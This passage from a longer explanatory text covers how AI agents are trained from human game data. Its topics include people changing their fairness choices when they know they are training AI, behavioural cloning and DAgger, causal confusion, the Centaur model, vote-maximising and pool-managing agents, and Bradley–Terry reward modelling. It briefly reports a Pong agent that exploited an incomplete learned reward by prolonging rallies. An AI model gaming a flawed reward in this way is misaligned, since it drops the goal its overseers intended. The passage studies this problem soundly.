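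The result also matters for attempts to correct the data. Treiman and colleagues note that earlier machine-learning work assumes people who manipulate their own data do so rationally, choosing the best response to the algorithm. A researcher who corrected the data on that assumption would expect players in the 2025 study to accept low offers, and would therefore misinterpret their refusals.

People who set out to teach a machine don't always teach it fairness. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist and antisemitic messages, and the company shut the account down within 16 hours. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) cites a preprint by Treiman, Ho and Kool on how favouritism towards one's own group biases how people train AI.

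### Dictators who train an algorithm

Unlike a responder, who gives up money to resist an unfair offer, a dictator profits from unfairness. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, studied what dictators do when an algorithm learns from them. Participants first earned an endowment of 1,200 points by completing five tedious tasks, in which they searched for a sequence of digits in a grid of zeros and ones. The researchers wanted participants to feel entitled to their money but to have equal amounts. They then paired the participants and made one member of each pair the dictator for the rest of the game.

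Each dictator made 30 choices between two ways of dividing points, worth €1 per hundred. The researchers varied how unequal the options were, the total points each distributed, and whether the dictator got more or less than the receiver. A random forest, an algorithm that combines the predictions of many decision trees, used the 30 choices to predict what the dictator would do in a 31st round, and the program carried out the predicted choice. Players earned their payoffs from one randomly selected choice and from the algorithm's choice.

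Everyone knew all this in advance, including that the dictator's choices were the algorithm's only training data. The five treatments differed in whom the algorithm would affect and what the dictator could lose.

| Treatment | Whom the algorithm decides for | What happens to the payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The current pair | Each player is paid according to his role |
| Externality | The current pair and a future pair | As in Baseline |
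| Offspring | The current pair and a future pair | Current players also get a percentage of what the future player in the same role earns |
| Switch | The current pair | The algorithm's payoffs to dictator and receiver may be swapped, with 50% probability |
| Offspring Switch | The current pair and a future pair | As in Offspring, but what the current players get from the future pair may be swapped, with 50% probability |

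Telling dictators that their choices would also affect a future pair, or giving them a share of that pair's earnings, made no significant difference to how often they chose selfishly, but the possibility of a swap did. Dictators in Switch tried to reduce inequality, and those in Offspring Switch chose the selfish option significantly less often than those in either Offspring or Switch. The later version of *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, published in 2022, also concludes that people who know their training will affect a future generation behave more prosocially only when the algorithm's choices might harm them too.

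Klockmann and colleagues describe this as a sense of responsibility between generations, but some of it could be dictators avoiding risk. Suppose the selfish option pays the dictator €8 and the receiver €2, while the equal option pays each of them €5. If the algorithm learns to choose the selfish option and a coin toss may swap the payoffs, the dictator gets €8 or €2, an average of €5. If it learns to choose the equal option, the dictator gets €5 for certain. Choosing selfishly is still worth more on average, because it also pays €3 more whenever one of today's choices is selected for payment. But a cautious dictator may prefer to teach the algorithm to share, even without caring about the receiver. The further drop in selfishness from Switch to Offspring Switch is better evidence of concern for the future pair, but it isn't conclusive, because the second coin toss also put the dictator's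 income from that pair at risk.

A companion experiment by the same three economists, published in the *European Economic Review* in 2025, used a similar game. Dictators chose more selfishly when responsibility for training the algorithm was spread over many contributors.

Most real training data come from many contributors. No visitor to the Moral Machine, for example, could reasonably feel that the result depended on him. Each contributor also has less financial reason to teach the machine to be generous. Suppose a generous choice costs a player €1 and a kinder machine would be worth €3 to him. He gains €2 by choosing generously if he is the only trainer, but loses about 70 cents if he is one of ten equal trainers, because his choice then adds only about 30 cents to what the machine is worth to him.

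### Why the two teams' results differ

Treiman and colleagues found that people changed their behaviour even for an AI they would never meet. Klockmann and colleagues found that effects on future people didn't change dictators' choices unless the dictators were also at risk. The experiments made different comparisons, so these findings don't necessarily conflict. Treiman's controls knew nothing about any training, whereas Klockmann's baseline dictators already knew that an algorithm was learning from them and would make a decision that affected their own pair. If this knowledge had made them more generous, it would have done so in all five treatments, and comparing the treatments couldn't have revealed the effect.

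The machine's role also differed between the studies. In Treiman's 2023 and 2024 experiments, the AI learned to be a proposer, so a player who rejected bad offers was training a future opponent to treat responders better. Klockmann's algorithm took over the dictator's role, so training it to be generous meant teaching it to give away the dictator's money, except where a swap might make the dictator the recipient. The 2025 study by Treiman and colleagues complicates this explanation, because players refused unfair offers even though they were training a responder that they might later want to exploit.

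Cost may also have mattered. A responder in the 2023 experiments could lose at most 15 cents by refusing an unfair offer, while a dictator who gave up 300 points would lose €3 if that choice was selected for payment. Treiman's players also saw a reminder in every round, and nothing suggested that thousands of other trainers would reduce their influence.

These differences suggest that players will probably be stricter about fairness than usual when teaching the machine takes little sacrifice and they feel that what it learns is up to them. They will probably be more selfish than usual when generosity takes a large sacrifice and they are one of many people training the machine. Nobody appears to have varied all of these conditions in one experiment, so this prediction is tentative.

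### What a learner makes of the log

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who aren't training anything accept $3 out of $10 three times in four, and that people who know they are training an AI accept it only 60% of the time. Both groups always accept $5. An AI proposer that maximises its own expected earnings would compare two offers:

| | Expected earnings from offering $3 | Expected earnings from offering $5 |
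|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log | 0.75 × $7 = $5.25 | $5.00 |
| Log from players who know they are training | 0.60 × $7 = $4.20 | $5.00 |

An agent trained on the ordinary log offers $3. An agent trained on the log from players who knew they were training a machine offers $5, so those players succeeded in making it fair. If this second agent later plays against people who aren't training anything, it earns 25 cents less per round than it could have. Its owner might consider that an error, though the people it plays against might not.

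An agent that imitates the same log while playing as a responder on somebody's behalf will reject four in ten of the $3 offers, although that person would ordinarily reject only one in four. Over a hundred such offers, this costs the person an extra $45.

A designer might instead try to infer how much players care about fairness. In a simple model, the probability of accepting an offer of x dollars is

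P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(x − f))

where f is the price in dollars that the player puts on fairness. An acceptance rate of 75% at $3 gives f = 1.90, and a rate of 60% gives f = 2.59. If the players value fairness equally in both cases, the extra 0.69 is what teaching the machine is worth to them. The log from the training session contains only the sum, so a learner that treats it as ordinary behaviour attributes all of it to fairness. It would then predict that people accept $2 offers 36% of the time in everyday play, when the true figure in this example is 52%. A later section takes up errors of this kind, which come from a wrong model of the chooser.

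More data from players who know about the training would not reduce the bias, because each additional player adds the same bias. Combining logs can make the problem worse if they don't record what the players knew. Some players would have been teaching and others not, and the learner would treat the difference in their choices as a difference in values.

### Distorted data or better data

Treiman and colleagues treat the shift as a distortion. They argue that algorithms are trained on the assumption that people's behaviour is unbiased, but people who know they are training an AI stop behaving as they normally would. This view is clearly right if the machine is meant to predict what people do.

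If the agent's job is to act well, the choices people make when they know they are training it may be the better guide. Knowing that a machine will copy or respond to their conduct gives them a reason to consider how it ought to behave, which they may not do when they are only playing for cents. They may then choose more by what they think is right than by what they would gain. The participants who trained an AI for strangers gave up a little money with no direct benefit to themselves, which is at least some evidence that they endorsed what they were teaching it.

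This argument doesn't extend to the selfish shift among dictators who share responsibility. Whether a machine ought to divide money fairly doesn't depend on how many people trained it, so a player who becomes more selfish as the number of trainers grows is hardly expressing a considered view about how the machine should act, and the shift is better understood as a distortion. Klockmann and colleagues argue from their dictators' choices that most people are not ideal models of ethical behaviour and that machines therefore need explicit ethical rules, especially in societies where people can be fairly sure of staying in their present position.

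Even a well-meant lesson can mislead a learner that copies it literally. A responder might refuse $4 to push an AI towards offering $5, even though he would be content with $4 himself. He wants the AI to offer $5, but he doesn't endorse refusing $4 as a general rule.

Researchers could separate the two readings by letting players set the machine's rule directly, for example by naming the lowest offer it should make or accept. They could then check whether people's rules were closer to the choices they made when training the machine or when not training it. They could also show players both sets of their own choices and ask which one they would want a machine to learn from.

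It would also help to vary what players know about the learning algorithm. The 2023 experiments left this unspecified, and Treiman and colleagues expect that people would become more punitive if they knew the AI was trying to maximise its own rewards. If the same person refuses $3 under one description of the algorithm and accepts it under another, the refusal is a teaching tactic. A refusal that persists under every description is more likely to reflect what the player thinks is right.

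Researchers would also need to measure how each person changes, since the existing comparisons are mostly between groups. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught* addresses a different question, but its design could be adapted. Participants respond to ultimatum offers in a baseline phase, go through a learning phase, and then respond to offers from new proposers. An experiment on AI training could put the training in the middle phase. Everyone would have to complete the baseline first, because of the habit that Treiman and colleagues found, and a comparison group could see the webcam without training anything. Raising the bonus from cents to dollars would show how much people would pay to teach a machine fairness.

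## Copying players' choices with imitation learning

The simplest use of a log of play is to train an agent to do what the players did. Behavioural cloning, the most basic form of imitation learning, treats this as a prediction problem. Each training example pairs a state with the action a player took in it. A model, usually a neural network, takes the state as input and outputs a probability for every available action. Training adjusts the model until it gives the recorded actions high probabilities, and the fitted model is then the agent's policy.

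### Fitting the policy

Engineers usually measure the fit by the cross-entropy loss. The loss for a single choice, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the action the player took. It is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01, so confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. The loss for the whole log is the average over all choices.

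In the invented dilemma from the first section, 70 of 100 players swerved and 30 stayed in their lane. A policy that swerves with probability p has a loss of

L(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is zero when 0.7/p = 0.3/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.7.

| Probability of swerving | Loss in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 |

No policy can get a loss below 0.61 on this log, because all hundred players faced the same state but chose differently. If the log also recorded each player's group, the model could swerve with probability 0.9 for group A and 0.4 for group B, and the loss would fall to 0.46.

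### Sampling or taking the likeliest action

The engineer still has to decide how the agent will use these probabilities. If the agent samples its action from the fitted policy, it will swerve in about 700 of 1,000 such dilemmas, matching the players' rate of 70%. If it always takes the most likely action, it will swerve in all 1,000, even though the training and the loss are the same.

A common evaluation measures how often a copy agrees with players, which favours an agent that always makes the majority choice. If 70 of 100 players swerve and 30 stay, an agent that always swerves agrees with a randomly chosen player 70% of the time. One that samples its choices in the same proportions agrees only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). An engineer who picks the version with higher agreement will therefore get an agent that ignores the 30 players who stayed. This may be the better choice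 for a car, since a manufacturer would find it hard to defend a vehicle that chooses at random whom to hit. It is clearly worse for a simulation of how people behave, which should reproduce the variation in their choices.

### Errors that add up

A clone learns only from states that players reached. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain that a single mistake can take the learner into situations quite unlike those in the demonstrations, where it is likely to make more mistakes.

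Ross and Bagnell had already put a bound on the damage. Suppose the clone errs with probability ε at each step in the states that players visited, and each bad step adds at most 1 to the loss. In a game of T steps, the first mistake can spoil all the steps after it. Summing over the steps where that mistake could occur gives an expected loss of at most about εT²/2, and the published bound, εT², has the same form. The loss can therefore grow with the square of the game's length. A clone that errs once in a thousand steps and never recovers will spend, on average, about 5 steps of a 100-step game off course, but about 19 steps of a 200-step game. A drive in the DISC data has roughly 2,100 readings, and if the same clone made a decision at each one, it would be off course for more than half of the drive on average.

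This is a worst case, since a car that drifts slightly can often steer back. A dilemma that players settle with one click has only one step, so errors can't compound. The problem is more serious for role-playing games like *Papers, Please*, where an agent that wrongly takes one bribe may end up in a part of the story that few honest players saw.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It starts by cloning the demonstrations. The clone then plays, and a person labels the states it reaches with the action they would have taken there. The engineer adds these labels to the earlier data, trains a new policy on everything, and repeats. In early rounds the person may share control, as in the formula that *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) gives for the policy that gathers the data:

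π = βπ* + (1 − β)π̂

Here π* is the person's policy, π̂ is the clone's, and β is the probability that the person is in control at a given step. *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that the main advantage is that the learner sees how to recover from its own mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on steering in the racing game *Super Tux Kart*, with a human expert, and on *Super Mario Bros.*, with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. It outperformed earlier methods in both games.

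With DAgger, the extra loss can grow in proportion to the length of the game instead of its square, but only if a mistake can be corrected before it does much harm. Many moral dilemmas don't meet this condition, because harm such as hitting a pedestrian can't be undone. DAgger also changes the data, because people who label a machine's states know that they are teaching it, and the experiments by Treiman and colleagues suggest that this knowledge affects what they choose. They are also judging situations that they did not bring about, so their answers are more like replies to a questionnaire than choices made during play.

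### Copying the wrong cue

A clone can also fail by learning to respond to something that accompanies the players' choices but doesn't cause them. The usual example is a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking extremely well in the recorded data, so a clone whose input includes the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on and ignore pedestrians in the road. When that clone drives, it never brakes, because the light stays off until it does.

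De Haan and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, identified this problem and found evidence of it in natural imitation tasks. More data of the same kind would not help, because the light would accompany braking in every new drive. The loss does not reveal the problem either. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, note that confused agents have a low loss on recorded data but perform poorly when they act for themselves.

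*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) covers a common special case where the false cue is the player's own previous action. Drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, so a clone given recent history can fit the log well by repeating the previous action. It will then do badly at the moments that matter in a dilemma, when a driver who has been going straight suddenly swerves.

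De Haan and colleagues' solution breaks the observation into separate factors, trains one policy that can work with any subset of them, and then lets the agent act to find out which subset works. Twenty factors have about a million subsets. They validated the method only in simplified settings, and it requires trying out policies that may be wrong, which is acceptable in a simulator. Pfrommer and colleagues instead vary the state in which each demonstration begins and use the results to mask misleading factors, without asking the expert anything further. They tested this on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching with a jointed arm.

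Designers of dilemma games can protect against misleading cues more easily by randomising the scenarios. If the smaller group always stood on the right, a clone could learn to swerve right regardless of how many people stood on each side. The Moral Machine varies its attributes independently, which removes most of these accidental correlations, but this can't remove a cue that nobody thought to vary.

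### Imitating people at scale

Centaur is the most ambitious attempt so far to copy human choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, converted 160 psychology experiments into a text dataset called Psych-101, which contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants. Each entry contains the instructions and the full sequence of what one participant saw and chose. To make Centaur, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, by continuing its training on Psych-101. They left the original parameters fixed and trained a set of additional ones, equal to 0.15% of the total.

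Binz and colleagues used behavioural cloning with a cross-entropy loss. They computed the loss only on the words that recorded a participant's response, so that the model would learn to predict people's responses rather than the experimenters' instructions. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor.

The training data came from 90% of the participants, and the test data came from the rest. Centaur's average loss on the new participants' choices was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for specialised psychological models. At these losses, Centaur typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

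Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that differed from its training data. The training data included a task about spaceships searching planets for treasure, and Centaur still predicted choices well when the story was about magic carpets (a loss of 0.51, against 0.63 for Llama). It also did well when a gambling task had three options instead of two (0.42 against 0.62), and in logical reasoning, which they had deliberately left out of the training data (1.65 against 1.92). They ran several further tests that were absent from the training data, including the Moral Machine, and report that Centaur captured people's behaviour in all of them.

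Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur on its own responses in three tasks, because predicting a person's next choice from that person's real history doesn't show whether errors compound. In one gambling task it scored 54.1 points on average, close to the human average of 52.8. In another it reproduced the range of learning strategies found among people instead of a single average strategy. In the third, which used four economic games, it predicted other people's responses with 64% accuracy but an artificial agent's with only 35%. Human participants had also struggled to predict the agent. These are good results, but the researchers didn't run this kind of test on most of the 160 experiments.

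Critics have questioned whether prediction of this kind explains anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) examines the limits of prediction as explanation in cognitive science, and another critique is titled *Centaur: A model without a theory*. Binz and colleagues partly agree, since they describe turning Centaur into a theory as the next step. They also acknowledge that their data come mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations and include little information on individual differences such as age or personality.

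The lack of a theory matters more to the designer of an autonomous agent, who needs to know which choices to copy, than to someone who only wants to predict what people will do. Psych-101 contains people's lapses as well as their considered decisions, and a model lowers its loss by reproducing both.

### Copying a formula instead of people

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used the same kind of training with a different teacher. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, on choices that they had calculated from a formula. No people made any of the choices. The formula scores a strategy x as

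(1 − κ) × (expected payoff against the likely opponent) + κ × (expected payoff if both players used x)

They set κ to 0 for a "rational" agent, which cares only about its own payoff, and to 0.5 for a "moral" agent, which cares equally about its own payoff and about what would happen if everyone acted as it does.

The training examples came from a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player chooses to cooperate or defect and the other sees that choice before making their own. In one example, both get 81 if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other gets 34. The calculation assumes that an opponent who moves second will cooperate 28% of the time after cooperation and 11% of the time after defection, the average rates that human players in an earlier experiment expected of each other. Cooperating first then has an expected payoff of 0.28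 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2, compared with 43.7 for defecting, so the rational agent opens by cooperating. When it moves second after a cooperator, it defects, because 90 is more than 81. Under the moral formula, the second mover cooperates instead, because a strategy that returns cooperation scores 65.3 and one that exploits it scores 56.6.

Lu and colleagues trained each agent on 400 such examples, with the reasoning written out, and then asked both agents about self-driving cars. The human answers came from smaller surveys that three of the Moral Machine's creators had published in 2016, although Lu and colleagues describe this as a test on the Moral Machine itself. In the first test, a car could kill its passenger or ten pedestrians. Of 182 people, 79% thought it moral to sacrifice the passenger when they imagined being that passenger, and 74% when they imagined somebody else in the car.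 Both agents chose to sacrifice the passenger 100% of the time. GPT-4o did the same without the extra training, so this test doesn't show that the formulas had any effect.

In a second test, participants rated from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to buy each kind of car if 20 pedestrians were at risk.

| Type of car and who is in it with the buyer | People | Rational agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|
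| Saves the most lives, family member | 27 | 20 | 66 |
| Saves the most lives, co-worker | 37 | 88 | 67 |
| Protects passengers, family member | 46 | 0 | 7 |
| Protects passengers, co-worker | 41 | 1 | 2 |

People preferred the car that would protect them, but neither agent did. The moral agent was at least consistent, as Lu and colleagues had hoped. They interpret the rational agent's drop from 88 to 20 as self-interest responding to higher stakes. But a self-interested buyer should want the protective car, and the rational agent's willingness to buy it was close to zero. The formula also has no term for family.

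The agents also did not copy the formula exactly. In the prisoner's dilemmas used for testing, the rational agent always cooperated when it moved first, although defecting would have scored higher given its stated prediction of what its opponent would do. Lu and colleagues suspect that their selection of training examples caused this. To distinguish the rational agent from other types, they had included many games in which cooperating first was the best move, so the agent may have learned the move without learning the reason for it.

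A formula avoids the noise and inconsistency of human players. But someone has to choose the formula and the value of κ, so the agent reflects that person's idea of morality instead of what players showed they cared about.

### Clones as partners

Imitation learning can also provide practice partners for an agent that is trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs far more play than people can supply, so researchers train models to imitate the players in a few hundred recorded games and let the agent practise with those models.

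Carroll and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, used imitation learning to copy how people play a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and score points together by delivering dishes. They recorded pairs of people playing, trained a model to imitate them, and then trained an agent by reinforcement learning with that model as its partner. Other agents learned by playing with copies of themselves. These agents did very well with their own copies, but when paired with a model of a human player, they did much worse than agents trained for such a partner. Agents trained for a human partner also did better with real people, but by a smaller margin.

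That weakening is a reason for caution because later work often reuses the clones. *BCR-DRL* (2024) still used Carroll and colleagues' cloned players as the human partners in its *Overcooked* tests. The clones are also trained on little data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* had between 28 and 31 recorded games for each of four kitchens. An agent that does well with a clone may have adapted to that clone's peculiarities, and testing it with the same clone would not reveal this.

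Cooking together is not a dilemma, since both players want to raise the same score. (A later section describes a kitchen in which a player has to give something up to help the other.) The next two studies used simulated people in games where individual and collective interests conflict.

### Winning simulated votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues devised a game for *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). In each of ten rounds, four players receive coins and decide how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players. If the rule is to share equally, each coin a player contributes earns the group 1.6 coins but returns only 0.4 to that player, so a selfish player contributes nothing. One player always receives 10 coins per round. The other three all receive the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins depending on the group.

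The agent's task was to choose the rule for dividing the fund. Koster and colleagues first recorded people playing and trained neural networks to imitate how they contributed and how they voted between rules. The agent, another network, then learned by reinforcement learning to divide the fund to win as many of the simulated players' votes as possible. The reward contained no definition of fairness. New groups of people then played ten rounds under the agent's rule and ten under a rival, and voted for the one they wanted to play again for money. Koster and colleagues added these games to their data and repeated the process.

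| Rival rule | Share of votes for the agent's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| Each player gets back 1.6 times what he put in | 60.8% |
| Payment according to the fraction of his coins each player put in | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on simulated players who maximise their own earnings | 57.2% |
| People trained as referees and paid per vote | 63.3% |

The winning rule paid players mostly according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, which helped those who started with less. It returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins. In the most unequal groups, it got 47.4% of the votes against the third rule in the table, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie.

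The most informative comparison for judging the value of copying people is between Koster and colleagues' rule and a rival trained on self-interested simulated players. They built both rules in the same way, except that the rival's simulated players had learned to maximise earnings instead of imitating people. In unequal groups, the rival gave most of the fund to the three poorer players. The richest player soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up with less. When all four players started with equal amounts, the two rules did about equally well (47.9% for the rule trained on clones), so the human data seem to have helped only when players started with unequal amounts. An objective based on votes can also favour three players at the expense of the fourth (discussed in a later section).

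### Managing a common pool

Three years later, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) replaced the votes with money. The game starts with a pool of 200 units. In each round, a manager offers some of the pool to each of four players, who keep what they like and return the rest. What they return grows by 40%, but the pool can never exceed 200. If everybody keeps 29% of each offer, the pool lasts indefinitely. A player who keeps more does better as long as the others don't do the same.

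The clones learned from 537 recorded games. Each received nine numbers (the four current offers, the four previous contributions and the size of the pool) and had a memory of earlier rounds. It assigned probabilities to ranges of possible contributions, picked the most likely range and drew a random number within it. Less common responses could therefore disappear, much as the thirty players who stayed do in the invented example. Koster and colleagues used four versions of the network, which restored some variety. They had selected these versions partly because they produced high earnings under sensible rules and low earnings under a random one, so they were not necessarily the versions that best matched people. Even so, the distributions of earnings and inequality in simulated games closely overlapped those in games with new human players.

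The manager trained only on clones, and its reward was the total that the players kept over 40 rounds. Koster and colleagues then tested it on 40 new groups of people and compared it with three fixed rules, each also played by 40 groups. Equal offers encouraged freeloading, and only 5% of those games lasted all 40 rounds. When offers were proportional to each player's last contribution, 60% of games lasted, but never with all four players still active, because anyone who returned nothing got nothing from then on. Under a mixture of the two rules, 30% lasted. Under the trained manager, 65% lasted, more than half of them with all four players still active, and players earned about two and a half times as much as under the proportional rule, with less inequality. The manager cut off players who returned nothing, usually for one to five rounds, and then drew them back with a generous offer.

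Training against clones carries a risk related to compounding errors. The manager is trained to make the clones return more, which may lead it to make offers that no person in the data received, and the clones' responses to such offers are guesses. Koster and colleagues reduced the risk by including 234 games that people had played under an early version of the manager, and later retrained both the clones and the manager on 990 games. This resembles DAgger because people supply data about the situations the learner creates.

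They also wrote a simple rule that imitated the manager. The rule mixes equal and proportional offers, with a weight of (R/200)²² on equal offers, where R is the size of the pool. The weight is about 0.32 at 190 units and practically zero at 100, so the rule shares widely only when the pool is nearly full. In a second experiment, players earned about as much under this rule as under the trained manager, and inequality was lower. In a third, players earned somewhat more under the retrained manager than under the rule, but inequality was again higher. When new groups played three games in a row, their earnings rose from game to game under the retrained manager and fell under the proportional rule.

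Players nevertheless preferred the simple rule to the retrained manager. They judged the rule fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play with it again. The instructions may account for part of this preference, since Koster and colleagues explained how the simple rule worked but told players only the trained manager's goal.

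## Turning choices between two outcomes into a reward

A clone repeats what players did in similar situations. A reward model instead scores each outcome, so an agent can compare actions that no player took. Nobody observes these scores, so engineers need a formula that connects them to recorded choices. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

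### From odds to scores

The model gives each option a positive number, its strength p, and assumes that a person picks A over B with probability

P(A over B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

An option with twice its rival's strength wins two times in three. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, engineers commonly rewrite each strength as e^r, where the score r can be any number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) then gives

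P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Solving for the difference gives the natural logarithm of the odds:

r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

In the invented dilemma, 70 players swerved and 30 stayed, so the fitted difference is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. Only the difference matters. Scores of 0.85 and 0 fit the log exactly as well as scores of 100.85 and 100. (A later section discusses using the strengths as credences, the weights an agent gives to rival moral theories.)

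One justification for the formula is that people perceive each option's score with some random error and pick whichever looks higher. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, note that errors from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, produce the Bradley–Terry model, while normally distributed errors produce the older Thurstone–Mosteller model. The two models differ little here. If 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, Bradley–Terry predicts that 84% will prefer A to C, and Thurstone–Mosteller predicts 85%.

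Both predictions assume that preferences are transitive and that a single score determines them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists these among the Bradley–Terry assumptions that often fail in practice, along with the assumption that it doesn't matter who is choosing. It matters a lot in the invented example, where the fitted gap is 2.20 for group A and −0.41 for group B, and a gap of 0.85 describes neither group.

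The difference of 0.85 measures how predictably people chose, not how much worse it is to hit two people than one. If 99 of the 100 players had swerved, the difference would have been 4.6, even though the number of people at risk would not have changed. A mild preference that everybody shares therefore produces a larger difference than a strong one that divides people.

### A network that scores new cases

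For a neural network with adjustable parameters φ, the loss over N recorded choices is

L(φ) = −(1/N) Σ ln σ(r_φ(chosen) − r_φ(rejected))

where σ is the logistic function. Training lowers the loss by raising the scores of outcomes people picked above the scores of those they passed over. On the hundred choices above, the lowest possible loss is 0.61, the same as for the clone, because both methods are fitting the same 70%. The advantage of a reward model comes with many different dilemmas. The network then receives a description of each outcome, such as how many people the car hit and whether it swerved, and learns how each feature changes the score.

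The simplest score is a weighted sum of the features. Cousins and colleagues compared this with a more flexible model that lets each feature's contribution follow a curve or a step. They used choices between kidney patients and fitted a separate model to each person, with 15 people in one study and 40 in another. They had reason to expect the weighted sum to fail, because people describe using shortcuts, such as considering whether a patient has any dependents but not how many.

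The weighted sum correctly predicted 90% of new choices in the first study and 89% in the second, and the flexible model predicted 90% in both. The flexible model did better on simulated people whom the researchers had programmed to use shortcuts (89% against 85%). For real participants, its main advantage was that it showed how they decided. For example, one person considered how many years of life a transplant would add, but only if the patient had no dependents.

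A model can match people on ordinary cases and still mislead an agent on unusual ones. If somebody cares only whether a patient has dependents, a weighted sum will still rank a patient with six children well above a patient with one, so the agent would favour large families. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) questions whether stable preferences and weighted sums are appropriate assumptions for moral choices.

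### Training a policy on the scores

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) established the training loop that engineers now use in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks represent the policy and the reward. Others had already trained agents on human comparisons, but on much simpler tasks.

Their loop runs three processes at the same time. The policy plays and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to get higher scores from the reward model. The program selects pairs of one- to two-second clips from this play, and a person says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far, and the policy keeps playing with scores from the updated model.

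Training on a reward learned from 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched training on the true reward in simulated robotics. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. None of the tasks was a moral dilemma. For the standard tasks, the contractors who rated clips received a one- or two-sentence description of each task, so they were judging progress towards a goal somebody else had set. Raters asked which of two crashes is more ethical must also decide what the goal is.

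Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten was random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when a case is clear. On the hundred-player log, this assumption raises the fitted difference from 0.85 to 0.96, since the model now treats some of the thirty players' decisions to stay as mistakes. That is reasonable when people are judging backflips, but in a dilemma it means counting some of a moral minority's choices as errors.

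They also tested what happens when all the comparisons come from the start of training. An agent playing *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had learned from early play and captured only part of the true reward. Designers who fit a reward to an existing log of a dilemma game run the same risk, because the players aren't there to judge what the agent does later. (A later section covers how agents exploit errors in learned rewards more generally.)

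In the invented example, a policy that maximises these scores always swerves. But many algorithms also give the policy a bonus for keeping its actions random, and how consistently the trained policy swerves depends on the weight of that bonus, which has nothing to do with ethics. If the weight is c, the best policy picks each action with probability proportional to e^(r/c). With c at 1, the car swerves 70% of the time, as often as the players did. With c at 0.03, the weight Mbrice and colleagues used, it would practically never stay in its lane.

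Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model for a language model only needs to rank responses correctly. A correct ranking is also enough for an agent choosing between outcomes that are certain, but not for one that faces risk. Suppose hitting nobody scores 0, hitting one person scores −1 and hitting two scores −1.85. A car can swerve and be certain to hit one person, or stay on course with an even chance of hitting two people or nobody. Staying has an expected score of about −0.93, so the car stays. If hitting two people scored −3, the ranking would be the same, but staying would have an expected score of −1.5 and the car would swerve. Scores that reflect how predictably people chose are therefore a poor guide when outcomes are uncertain.

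### Choosing an act and judging one

The Bradley–Terry formula fits drivers' own choices as readily as raters' comparisons of clips, but the two kinds of data contain different information. Christiano and colleagues used ratings because people can recognise a good backflip without being able to make a robot perform one, and most reward models since then have also learned from ratings. In a dilemma, people can easily make the choice themselves or rate the options, but the choices they make differ from the ratings they give.

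*Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas* found that people's choices of what to do were more utilitarian than their judgments of the same acts. Participants generally said they would do things they had judged morally unacceptable. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013), 102 students answered both kinds of question. The judgment question began "Is it acceptable to" and the choice question began "Would you". Students with more psychopathic traits gave more utilitarian answers to the choice question but not to the judgment question.

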